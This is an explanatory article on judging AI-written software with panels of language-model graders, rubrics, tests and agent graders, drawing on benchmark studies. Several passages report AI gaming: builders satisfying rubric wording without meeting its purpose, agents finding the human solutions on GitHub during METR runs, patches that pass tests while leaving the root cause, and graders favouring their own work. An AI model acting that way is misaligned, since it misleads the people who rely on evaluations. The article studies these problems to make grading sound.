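# Using several AI models to grade software built by AI

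## What it means for AI models to grade software built by AI

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a working program from a description in plain English. They can also read a program and judge it. Developers and researchers now routinely have one model, the builder, write software and another, the grader, judge it. Most research papers call the grader an "LLM judge". Several graders that judge the same software separately form a panel. Panels often combine graders from different model families. A family is a group of models from one provider that share training data, methods or ancestry.

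The practice took its present shape in 2023 with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could replace people in comparing chatbots' answers. GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched one another. The paper also described biases that researchers have studied ever since. LLM judges tended to favour whichever answer came first and to overrate padded ones. They may also have favoured their own answers, but there was too little data to confirm this. Researchers soon began using LLM judges on software. In *From Code to Courtroom*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) counted 42 studies by August 2025 that used LLM judges in software engineering, 27 of them on generated code.

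Suppose a hairdresser wants customers to book appointments online, and model A builds the application. It must meet 100 requirements, such as preventing a customer from booking a slot that someone else holds and freeing the slot after a cancellation. Models A, B and C, from three different providers, then grade the application using the same list and the same code. Without seeing the others' marks, each model records a yes or no for every requirement and gives a reason, which produces 300 verdicts in total. Model A is included as a grader because comparing its marks with those of B and C may reveal whether it is lenient towards its own work.

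### What a grader receives and returns

He, Shi and colleagues write grading as a function:

$$E(\mathcal{T}, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{R}) \rightarrow (\mathcal{Y}, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{F})$$

Here $E$ is the grader. It takes the type of grading $\mathcal{T}$ (judge one program, compare two, rank several), the criteria $\mathcal{C}$, the item to judge $\mathcal{X}$ and, optionally, a reference $\mathcal{R}$, such as a solution already known to work. It returns a result $\mathcal{Y}$ (a score, a ranking or a choice) and may also return an explanation $\mathcal{E}$ and feedback $\mathcal{F}$ for improving the program. In the booking example, $\mathcal{X}$ is the application, $\mathcal{C}$ is the list of 100 requirements, $\mathcal{Y}$ is a column of 100 marks and $\mathcal{E}$ is the reasons for them. There is no $\mathcal{R}$, since nobody has built a correct version to compare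 with.

A model can grade much less accurately without a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 gradings, but in only 3 when it had a reference solution. It could solve some of these problems when asked directly, but the wrong answer it was shown misled it. Today's models are far better at mathematics, so the figure of 14 is out of date. Still, a model that can solve a problem may fail to grade an answer to it correctly.

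Some graders see much more than the finished code. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a panel of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 that judged programs for finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate quantities such as stress and heat flow by dividing an object into small pieces. Each grader received the original task, a log of the builder's reasoning and actions, the submitted code, a reference implementation and the benchmark results. The graders had to separate tests the builder had planned from tests it had actually run. They returned labels from a shared codebook, gave reasons and flagged any uncertainty. An adjudicator then reviewed the evidence again along with all three sets of labels, and could add a label that all three graders had missed. Other set-ups are much simpler. The grading prompt in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify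 Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), written for research answers rather than code, requires only a "yes" or "no" on each criterion and a brief justification.

### Scoring one program, choosing between two, marking a list

An AI model asked to grade a short currency conversion program might rate its readability 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 and note that one function does too many jobs. It might instead compare two converters and choose the one that handles a missing exchange rate. It could also check the program against a list of requirements, mark "rounds to two decimal places" as met and "rejects negative amounts" as not met, and point to the line where the check should be.

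Scoring ten programs takes only ten gradings. But Zheng and colleagues warned that scores may fail to separate two answers of nearly equal quality, and may shift when the model behind the grader changes. Comparing programs in pairs should be steadier, though the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of programs. Ten programs make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested both forms in *WebDevJudge*, using 654 pairs of web applications that human experts had already compared. A grader scoring one application received the user's request, the code, the criteria and, if the model could read images, a screenshot. A grader choosing between two received the code and screenshots of both. GPT-4.1 matched the experts' preference in 60.9% of cases when it scored the applications one at a time, and in 70.3% when it saw them side by side. The test favours the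 side-by-side form because the experts' verdicts were also preferences. A comparison also doesn't help the hairdresser, who has one application and wants to know what is wrong with it.

Grading against a checklist splits one broad judgment into many small ones. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) pairs 369 real requests for web applications with 5,088 acceptance criteria, about 14 per request. For each criterion, a grader decides whether the application implements it and must cite evidence from a recorded session of an AI agent using the application. The score for each group of criteria is the percentage met.

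People agree more often when they work from such a list. In Li and colleagues' study, two experts who compared web applications without one gave the same verdict on 65% of 100 pairs, with ties allowed. Two annotators who followed a tree of yes-or-no tests agreed on 92% of 50 pairs. It is less clear that models benefit in the same way, since written guidance only marginally improved the model graders' choices between two applications.

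*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives another argument for yes-or-no items. Raters use neighbouring points on a five-point scale inconsistently, whereas anyone writing a yes-or-no item has to state the threshold for acceptable work. Yes-or-no items lose nuance, and Jarmak suggests recovering some of it by asking several narrow questions instead of one broad one. A graded score still suits a decision that depends on degree.

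### Why people use AI graders at all

The simplest reason to have AI models grade AI-built software is volume. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double output, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a bundle of proposed changes that colleagues normally review before it joins the main code. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The company did not revert a larger share of its changes, which is mildly reassuring, but reverts miss many defects and are a weak indicator of how maintainable the code is.

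Developers elsewhere report the same pressure. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Among those who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before, while 22% found it easier. About 82% of the whole sample had used AI for review. Most thought it made their reviewing better and faster, yet those who used it had no less trouble keeping up than those who did not. This doesn't show that the tools fail to save time, because heavy workloads may lead people to use them.

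Automated tests are faster than any human or AI reviewer, and they should be used wherever they can settle a question. Jarmak would never ask a model whether a file exists or a test passes. But somebody has to write the tests, and a test covers only what its author thought of. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed described an AI-written fix that solved the problem but introduced a fault in how everyone views their mail. The team noticed the fault only after the change had gone in.

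Design and maintainability are even harder to test. A booking application can pass every test while repeating the same calculation of free slots in five files, and the next person to change it will probably miss one. Users also leave much of what they want out of the specification. Liu and colleagues found that 63.4% of the requests they collected were not fully specified. A grader that reads the request and the code can at least form a view on both problems. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, therefore combines tests with a model grader. In its worked example, a fix for a login flaw has to pass tests that submit an empty password, and a language model judges the quality of the code against a written rubric.

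AI agents that build software by planning and revising over many steps also rely on graders while they work. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes how a grader may rank candidate patches before anyone spends money running them, or decide when to stop and call a human. A bad grade then affects what gets built as well as the report on it. This is worrying because the same study found that irrelevant wording in the prompt could change verdicts on unchanged code.

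AI graders meet a real need, but their record on code is mixed. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) surveys the evidence and finds that the same grader can give different results on repeated runs. It also cites a grader that averaged only 55.4% accuracy at detecting security patches written to deceive it.

### Why use several

A single AI grader applies the same biases to every program it grades. It may mark programs down for missing comments or miss a certain kind of timing bug, and grading more programs with it will not average these biases out. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) raises this objection to single judges and instead uses committees to grade AI-written database queries. A query passes only if every member accepts it.

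The idea of grading with a panel of models owes much to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). Three small models from different families (Command R, Claude Haiku and GPT-3.5) each scored an answer independently, and their scores were combined by a vote or an average. On three question-answering datasets, the panel matched human judgments better than GPT-4 alone did, at less than a seventh of the price. Its errors also varied less from one graded model to the next, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points against 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. On one dataset, each model that was also a judge got its most favorable score from itself, a bias that pooling dilutes. These experiments covered question answering and chat, so they are a reason to try panels on software but not much evidence that panels work there.

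The hope behind a panel comes down to arithmetic. Suppose each of three graders gives a wrong verdict on 10% of items, and the errors fall independently. A majority vote is wrong only when at least two graders err on the same item, which has probability

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

If three graders each get 10 of 100 requirements wrong and their errors are independent, a majority vote gets about 3 wrong. If they always make the same errors, the vote also gets 10 wrong, and the second and third graders add cost without improving accuracy. Real panels fall somewhere in between, sometimes closer to the second case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models carried about as much information as two independent ones when deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

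### Agreement, accuracy and independence

It is easy to run three questions together here. Do the graders agree? Are they right? Are their mistakes independent?

The 300 verdicts on the booking application form a table with a row for each requirement and a column for each of the three graders. Agreement can be calculated as soon as grading ends by comparing these columns. Measuring accuracy requires a fourth column of known answers, which someone has established without the graders by running the code, planting a defect, or reviewing an item carefully. Measuring independence also requires the known answers, because it involves checking whether the graders make mistakes on the same rows more often than they would by chance.

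Jarmak gives the extreme case of two graders that pass everything. They agree on 100% of items and catch no defects. Milder cases are harder to notice. Imagine two graders that each get 20 out of 100 yes-or-no items wrong, and vary only how far their mistakes overlap:

| Items both graders get wrong | Items on which they agree | Accuracy of each grader |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 80% |
| 4 | 68 | 80% |
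| 0 | 60 | 80% |

Independent mistakes would overlap on about 4 items, since 20% of 20 is 4. The pair with perfect agreement is the least useful because the second grader repeats all of the first grader's mistakes. The pair that agrees on only 60 items is the most useful because every mistake by either grader shows up as a disagreement, which a person can then check. Accuracy is the same in every row, so readers given only the agreement rate would rank the pairs in reverse order of usefulness.

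High agreement can also mean that the graders are right. Their three columns would match whether they were right or made the same mistakes, and only known answers for at least a sample of the rows can show which is the case.

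## Setting the standard with tests and yes-or-no rubric items

Before models A, B and C grade the booking application, automated checks can show whether it builds and starts, whether its tests pass, and whether a security scanner finds known vulnerabilities in the libraries it uses. These checks normally give the same result every time, and a failure usually points to a particular piece of code. There is also little point in asking three models to grade the wording of the confirmation page if the application crashes before reaching it.

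Tests can check many of the 100 requirements. One test can send two simultaneous requests for the 10 a.m. slot and confirm that exactly one succeeds. Another can cancel an appointment and check that the slot becomes free. The test results should decide whether those requirements are met, even if the graders disagree. Having the graders mark these requirements is still useful, because the results of sound tests can serve as known answers for checking the graders.

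Machine checks can cover more than ordinary tests do. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods behind a coding benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. FrontierCode runs ordinary tests along with each project's build and style checks. It can limit which files a change may touch and how many lines it may add. It also checks the builder's own tests by running them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. Cognition prefers an LLM grader for softer qualities, such as whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions.

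But serious faults can also get past the machine checks. A logic bug is behaviour that breaks the implicit rules of how a program should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. If the booking application lets a customer cancel last week's haircut and collect a refund, nothing crashes, so catching the bug requires knowing that the application shouldn't allow this.

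### Code that passes its tests and still falls short

The best evidence on what tests miss comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. Its patch counts as correct if it passes tests that the model never sees.

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of whether the people who maintain such projects would accept these patches. Four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would in real life, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

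The maintainers would have merged roughly a third to a half of the AI patches that passed the tests, depending on the model. METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the test-passing AI patches still fell short, and the models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores.

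Maintainers rejected some patches for code quality alone, and others because they didn't fix the problem or broke something else. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting any patch that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were again roughly half their test scores.

The size of the gap today is unknown because the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is over a year old. Each model also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and try again, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. I am more confident in the direction of the gap than in its size.

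METR had noticed the problem on a much smaller scale in August 2025, when its *Research Update* compared test scores with a full manual review of work by Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The model passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs. METR researchers reviewed 15 of its patches, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was fit to merge as is. All four test-passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting, style or type errors. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix such a patch, compared with the average of 1.3 hours people had taken to do the original tasks.

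Four patches are too few to support a percentage, but the kinds of fault are useful to know. A style checker can quickly find the formatting errors that the tests missed, but a reader has to judge whether the documentation explains the right things.

The same problem is worse in security fixes. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious vulnerabilities. The models sometimes added fragile guard code that passed the tests but left the root cause in place. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports that a patch can stop a crash without fixing the bug, and that benchmark scores often don't reflect the difference.

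### Tests that fail correct code

Tests can also be unfair to the builder. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers remove faulty problems from an older benchmark to create SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. The company audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found that 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws in their tests or description.

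In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test file imported a function named `get_annotation`, which was not in the problem description, so a working solution that used any other name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One description covered only one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

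The 59.4% figure applies to problems on which a strong model struggled, where bad tests are most likely. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark if the tests for all the others are sound. METR's maintainers found a much lower rate. The tests rejected a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues they checked. The difference may be partly because OpenAI's reviewers were looking for tests that reject working code, while METR's maintainers were deciding whether a rejected patch was fit to merge.

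OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too, so good tests are evidently hard to write, even for professionals.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that a leaderboard should come with an audit trail that shows, among other things, the hidden requirements its tests assume. Identifying hidden requirements also helps when grading a single application. Suppose a test looks for a button labelled "Reserve" and model A has labelled it "Book now". Either the hairdresser's request should have specified the label, or the test should accept any button that makes a booking. FrontierCode handles some of these mismatches by having an LLM adapt the tests to the names a solution uses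 before they are run. This keeps rigid tests from failing good solutions, but somebody should check that the LLM's changes have not hidden a real failure.

### Writing a rubric item

Graders use rubric items to judge whatever the tests cannot decide, and their grades are of little use when an item is vague. Given the item "handles errors well", for example, model A might check for crashes, model B for polite messages and model C for entries in an error log. If A passes the item and B fails it, we learn little about the application from their disagreement, because they checked different things.

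A good rubric item makes one claim. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) uses a grading prompt that passes an item with several parts only if every part holds. The rule is sensible, but a "no" on a four-part item doesn't show the builder which part to fix.

A grader should also be able to understand the item on its own, without looking up item 12 or guessing which of three pages "the form" refers to. The grader must also have evidence that can settle the item. It can't observe customers, so it can't settle "Customers will find the error messages helpful," but it can read the code to check whether a message suggests another time.

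Finally, the author should label each item mandatory or optional before grading starts. Lu and colleagues call the mandatory items blockers, meaning faults that would make a maintainer refuse the change. If the hairdresser waits until after grading, it will be tempting to make the items the application failed optional.

Here is "handles errors well" rewritten as three items:

| Rubric item | Evidence | Mandatory? |
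|---|---|---|
| If another customer takes the slot first, the booking page tells the customer that the slot is no longer available. | The code that handles a rejected booking, and the message it displays | Yes |
| If the application fails to save a booking, it sends no confirmation email. | The order in which the code saves the booking and sends the email | Yes |
| Each error message on the booking page suggests a next step, such as choosing another time. | The text of the messages | No |

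The second item is now precise enough to test by cutting off the database, trying to book and checking whether an email goes out. The third still needs a reader, and a strict grader might treat what follows "such as" as required and fail a message that suggests phoning the salon instead. Raghavendra and colleagues tell graders in their prompt to treat such examples as illustrations, and that instruction is worth copying.

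Items about unwanted behaviour can also confuse people. In SWE Atlas, "yes" always means that the behaviour is present, so a "yes" to an item about unsafe code is a bad result, and the scoring software has to reverse it later. For a small project, it is simpler to word every item so that "yes" is a good result, as with the missing email above.

Other people should review the rubric items before the graders use them. SWE Atlas had three experts independently audit every task and dropped any item that at least two of them considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. FrontierCode also has rubric writers try to break their own rubrics. Each writer first tries to pass with a bad solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, then writes a good solution that differs from the expected one. The rubric is too loose if the bad solution passes and too rigid if the good one fails. The writer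 also produces four solutions of varying quality to check that their scores spread out between 0 and 100%.

### What a rubric adds to tests

SWE Atlas, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, measures how much a rubric can add. Its 284 tasks come from 18 open-source projects. Of these, 124 involve answering questions about a codebase, 90 involve writing new tests, and 70 involve refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. No test can grade the answers to the questions, so a language model marks them against a rubric alone. The other tasks combine a rubric with machine checks.

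For the test-writing tasks, the machine check is a mutation check. An expert prepares a broken version of the program by replacing the functions being tested with stubs that do nothing useful. The model's tests must pass on the working program and fail on the broken one. This catches tests that look thorough but check nothing. On one task, the broken version of a mail-handling function always returned 0. GPT-5.4 wrote a test for a mailbox of already-read messages, where 0 is also the correct result, so its test passed either way. The expert's solution used unread messages, which a working program marks as read and the stub leaves unread.

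The mutation check is deliberately coarse. A test suite may correctly fail when a function is removed but still pass when the function contains a subtle mistake. The rubric therefore includes items on whether the tests cover the required cases, and only those items are mandatory. Items on where the tests are located and whether they follow the project's conventions are optional and don't affect the final score.

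A refactoring task has about 18 tests and 17 rubric items on average. The tests confirm that the program still works and has the required interface. The mandatory rubric items check whether the model restructured the code, removed the old code and avoided harmful changes, while items on updating the documentation are optional. One task asked for a new method to replace two old ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left the old ones in place, which is the kind of problem the rubric is meant to catch. The new method also reran the same code on every call instead of reusing the first result, which a hidden test caught.

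If SWE Atlas had used tests alone, every model would have passed between 60% and 80% of the refactoring tasks. The share of solutions that met all the mandatory rubric items was about 15 to 40 percentage points lower. On the test-writing tasks, where the mutation check is a stronger signal, the gap was about 10 to 15 points.

Grader error may account for part of this. Suppose a task has 12 mandatory items and the grader wrongly fails 2% of the items that a solution meets. If those errors are independent, a flawless solution passes $0.98^{12} \approx 78\%$ of the time. But random error would not easily explain why the refactoring gap was concentrated in items about unfinished restructuring and leftover code. That concentration fits what the researchers saw in the patches.

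Raghavendra and colleagues also checked the graders, using kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance:

| Comparison | Basis | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 | 1,306 rubric judgments | 0.746 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 1,306 rubric judgments | 0.837 |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 1,306 rubric judgments | 0.739 |
| Opus 4.5 with itself, over five runs | 510 rubric evaluations | 0.983 |
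| Gemini 3 Pro and humans | 200 gradings | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 and humans | 200 gradings | 0.84 |
| Opus 4.5 and humans | 200 gradings | 0.88 |

Opus 4.5 gave the same verdict in all five runs on 99.2% of the items. Different models agreed with one another noticeably less. The comparison is rough, because the repeat runs used a different model and covered only answers to codebase questions, but it suggests that with clear items, most disagreement within a panel comes from real differences between graders. Running the same grader five times would mostly repeat its first verdict, including any mistakes.

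The agreement with humans is encouraging, and it led the researchers to choose Opus 4.5 as the benchmark's grader. But 200 gradings is a small sample, and it is hard to tell how much 0.88 could be improved without knowing how often two human experts agree on these items. The work in that sample also came from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, two of the three graders, so any leniency towards their own work would affect these figures. Raghavendra and colleagues advise developers to keep the grader's version fixed and to compare only scores from the same grader.

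### Would a maintainer merge it?

METR asked maintainers this question about one patch at a time. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tries to write maintainers' answers into the rubric in advance. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A solution that fails any rubric item marked as a blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the items it meets.

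An example from the first version shows how this goes beyond tests. The task was to create one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the error output. The user sees the same text, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer had made the proper form a blocker, so the solution failed.

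Version 2.0 has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on thoroughness, Cognition's term for conditions that a capable developer would infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if the request reports a bug that also exists in neighbouring code, the model should fix it in both places. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. Grok 4.7 dropped much further, from 47.6% to 28.6%.

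Unstated conditions bring back the problem OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where tests covered behaviour that the description left out. Unlike that behaviour, FrontierCode's conditions are supposed to be ones a good developer could work out, but somebody has to decide which conditions qualify. Cognition leaves that to the maintainers, with several rounds of review. This is probably the best available choice, yet METR's maintainers turned down nearly a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. A different maintainer might have chosen different blockers. Outsiders can't easily check these choices, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them.

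Cognition's audits also give a reason not to assume that merged code is correct. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged. Reviewers often found subtle cases that the original change had missed, and in one project an AI agent found a security vulnerability in the original change.

### What a written list leaves out

A rubric cannot catch a fault that no item covers, and adding more graders doesn't help. If none of the 100 requirements mentions the clocks going back, for example, the booking application might get full marks from all three graders and still show every customer the wrong time on the last Sunday in October.

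The instructions that make graders consistent can make this worse. The SWE Atlas prompt restricts the grader to checking whether the item holds, with no quality judgment of its own. A grader that follows it will not report a glaring fault next to the code it is checking. One remedy is to end with an open question about any serious problems the items did not cover. The hairdresser, or a developer acting for them, can check the answers and turn real problems into new items. The answers should not count toward the score, since each grader may raise different problems.

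A builder that can see the rubric may also satisfy its wording without serving its purpose. To pass the item about suggesting a next step, model A could add "please try again" to every error message, including the one for a slot that somebody else has taken, which wouldn't help the customer. Raghavendra and colleagues warn that future models may overfit to the vocabulary of their rubrics. Hidden tests have a related problem. In several of METR's 2025 runs, the agent found the human solution on GitHub, and METR had to discard those runs.

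The developer should give model A the requirements, so that it isn't graded on how well it guesses them, but not the exact wording of the rubric items or the test cases. For example, the developer should tell model A that two customers can't hold the same slot, but not that the test will try one booking from a phone and another from a laptop. If the graders' reasons go back to model A for a round of fixes, they reveal much of the rubric. Marks from the second round are then weaker evidence, unless the developer has kept some test cases back or written new ones for the same requirements.

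## Letting graders run a whole application

A grader that only reads the booking application's code has to predict what the program will do. That can work for a short function, but a whole application has far more code, and one requirement may depend on a few lines in several files. *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents build 22 systems, such as parsers and decoders, from published specifications. On the hardest ones, the agents' programs averaged roughly 6,000 to 10,000 lines, and 41% to 65% of their logged actions were spent reading code. A grader has to read the same code without having written any of it, and if it skips a file, its verdict may not show it.

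Many faults also appear only when parts of an application work together. In *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026), 14 models each built 32 web applications, extending each one over ten successive requests. After every follow-up request, a browser agent (a model that operates web pages by clicking and typing) tested the new feature, tested it in combination with an earlier one, and retested an earlier feature. The combinations consistently scored lowest. In the booking application, the code for the cancellation page and the code for the calendar might each look correct, but the calendar might still hide a cancelled slot because it loads an old copy of the day's bookings.

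### Graders that gather their own evidence

In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed using an agent as the grader, so that it could look for evidence instead of judging only the text it was given. Three AI systems attempted 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. Three experts marked the results separately and then debated until they agreed. On the work of one system, OpenHands, the agent grader matched the experts' consensus on about 90% of requirements. An ordinary LLM judge matched it on 60% to 71%, depending on whether it also saw a log of the system's work. The experts spent 86.5 hours on the whole exercise, while the agent took about two hours and cost $31.

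This first agent grader mostly read files. It mapped the project, located the files relevant to a requirement and opened them. Adding the ability to locate files raised its agreement with the experts from 82% to 90%, even though the projects had only hundreds of lines of code. Giving it a memory of its earlier verdicts made it worse, because one wrong verdict led to others. Starting each rubric item afresh is therefore sensible.

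Later graders operate the finished application. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) describes one in detail. The benchmark, from the evaluation company Vals AI, has 100 application specifications and 964 workflows, each a sequence of about ten steps a user might take.

The grader first turns a requirement into actions and an expected result, preferably before opening the application, so that the application's behavior doesn't become the standard. The grading system then starts the application and its database in containers, which isolate them from other programs, and checks that the application responds. In Vibe Code Bench, each workflow gets a fresh browser session, its own accounts and data, and at most 100 agent actions.

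While trying the feature, the grader should keep an evidence log. The grading prompt in *WebCompass* (2026) requires saved screenshots and a reproducible reason for every checklist score. For the booking application, the log should also include the server's replies and the relevant database records, since a page can show a confirmation for a booking that was never stored in the database. *WebGameBench* (2026) gives its grader only the application's address and specification. This suits browser games, but a grader with only that access couldn't check the hairdresser's database.

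Screenshots can lead a grader to pass or fail work wrongly. *WindowsWorld* (2026), which tests agents on desktop software, found that its judge sometimes passed an action that looked successful in the log when another window was covering the real result. The judge also failed actions whose result had appeared briefly and then gone out of view. *EVIDENT* (2026) reduced such problems by extracting the relevant evidence before judging. With the same judge and recorded sessions, agreement with humans was 89% to 97% using extracted evidence, compared with 58% to 72% using raw screenshots. The sessions showed agents doing tasks rather than graders testing applications, but extracting evidence could also make a grader's long evidence log easier to judge.

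The verdict should cite specific log entries. It should have a third option, "not tested", for items the grader couldn't try. Otherwise the grader must guess, and readers of the results can't tell those guesses from its other marks.

### Two customers, one slot

A booking application might be required to stop two customers from booking the same slot. A grader reading the code might find that the application checks whether 10 a.m. is free and then saves the booking. If two requests arrive together, both can pass the check before either is saved. A careful grader may spot this fault, called a race condition. The grader may also find a database rule that forbids two bookings for one slot, which should make the second save fail whatever the timing. But the grader can't confirm from the code alone that the running database has this rule.

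A running grader can open two browser sessions, one for Ana and one for Ben, while 10 a.m. is free. Ana books it. Ben's page still shows the slot, so he tries to book it too. If the application accepts both bookings, the requirement has failed. If it refuses Ben, the race condition may still be there, because a browser agent takes seconds between clicks and the dangerous gap may last only milliseconds. The grader therefore needs a short script that sends both requests at once, and it needs to run the script many times. If the fault shows up in one attempt out of ten, the chance of missing it in 20 independent attempts is

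$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

| What the panel needs to know | Reading grader | Running grader |
|---|---|---|
| Could two requests both pass the check? | Yes, if it finds the gap in the code | Only if an attempt hits the gap |
| Is the database rule in force? | It can see that the code defines the rule | It can inspect the running database |
| What does Ben see? | The message written in the code | The message on his screen |

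If the log shows two success replies and two bookings for 10 a.m., the item fails, however good the code looks. A clean run is weaker evidence of a pass. After 20 clean attempts, confirming that the database rule is in force would be more useful than running another 20.

This fault is common. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) had eight models build copies of 12 business products from written specifications, three times each. In 16 of the 24 copies of Calendly, an appointment-booking service, two people could book the same slot. Across all the products, the builds passed 79% of login and account tests but only 50% of the tests of simultaneous actions.

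### How much running helps

Li and colleagues compared models that read code with one that runs the application, using 502 small cases in which the grader had to decide whether a feature of a web page worked. GPT-4.1 read the code, and UI-TARS-1.5, a model built to operate screens, tried to use the feature. Both were right 75.1% of the time, but they tended to make opposite mistakes. GPT-4.1 passed 90% of the working features, and UI-TARS passed 70%. The published figures imply that UI-TARS caught about 81% of the faulty features and GPT-4.1 only about 57%. GPT-4.1 tended to accept code that looked relevant, while UI-TARS often failed to operate a feature and wrongly marked it as broken.

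Li and colleagues then combined the two graders, passing an interactive item if either one passed it. Agreement with the experts' preferences between applications rose from 65.0% to 66.2%. This rule makes sense when the running grader often fails features that work, but it also lets through any fault that the reader misses. For the double-booking item, a recorded failure should override a reader's pass.

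These models are over a year old, and the comparison changes both the model and the method. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without tools. They judged 516 recorded attempts at web searches, file and database work, and office tasks, and were scored on F1, which penalises both passing failed attempts and missing successful ones. With tools, GPT-5 mini rose from 59 to 72 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64 to 77. Allowing more actions helped, especially when the limit had been low, but more reasoning effort did not reliably help. The judges did not grade newly built applications, but they similarly had to check claims against the state of a real system.

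A grader that runs the application can also help the builder fix it. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a separate critic tested the builder's work and reported its findings, but was not allowed to change anything. On a set of command-line tasks, this raised the share solved by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points and cost 13% to 25% more. In one case, a builder had rewritten an old business program in Python, and the new version had passed the builder's own checks. The critic tried a subtraction that went below zero and found that the result included a minus sign, which the original program would have left out. The builder fixed the error and passed the final tests.

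A model that grades an application by running it has to be good at operating software, and a model that is good at building software may not be. Tran and colleagues had people and models carry out the same 1,401 steps on 18 applications. Pairs of human reviewers agreed on 89% to 94% of the steps they shared. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the reviewers on 86%, but GPT-5.2 agreed on only 36%, although it was one of the best builders in the study. Tossing a coin would give about 50%, so GPT-5.2's errors were probably systematic. The software around the model also matters. *You Don't Know Until You Click* (2025) reports a correlation with human assessments of 0.85 for its purpose-built testing agent, compared with 0.58 for Browser Use, a general browser agent.

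### When the grader is at fault

A grader that runs the application can fail for reasons unrelated to the application. It may use the wrong start command, lose its connection or run out of time. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) warns that errors by general-purpose browser agents can confound the evaluation of the application. Vibe Code Bench marks every workflow as failed if the application doesn't start, which is reasonable when the builder had to supply a working start command. But it also marks a workflow as failed if the grader times out without returning a result. In a small panel, such a timeout should be recorded as "not tested" and the workflow tried again.

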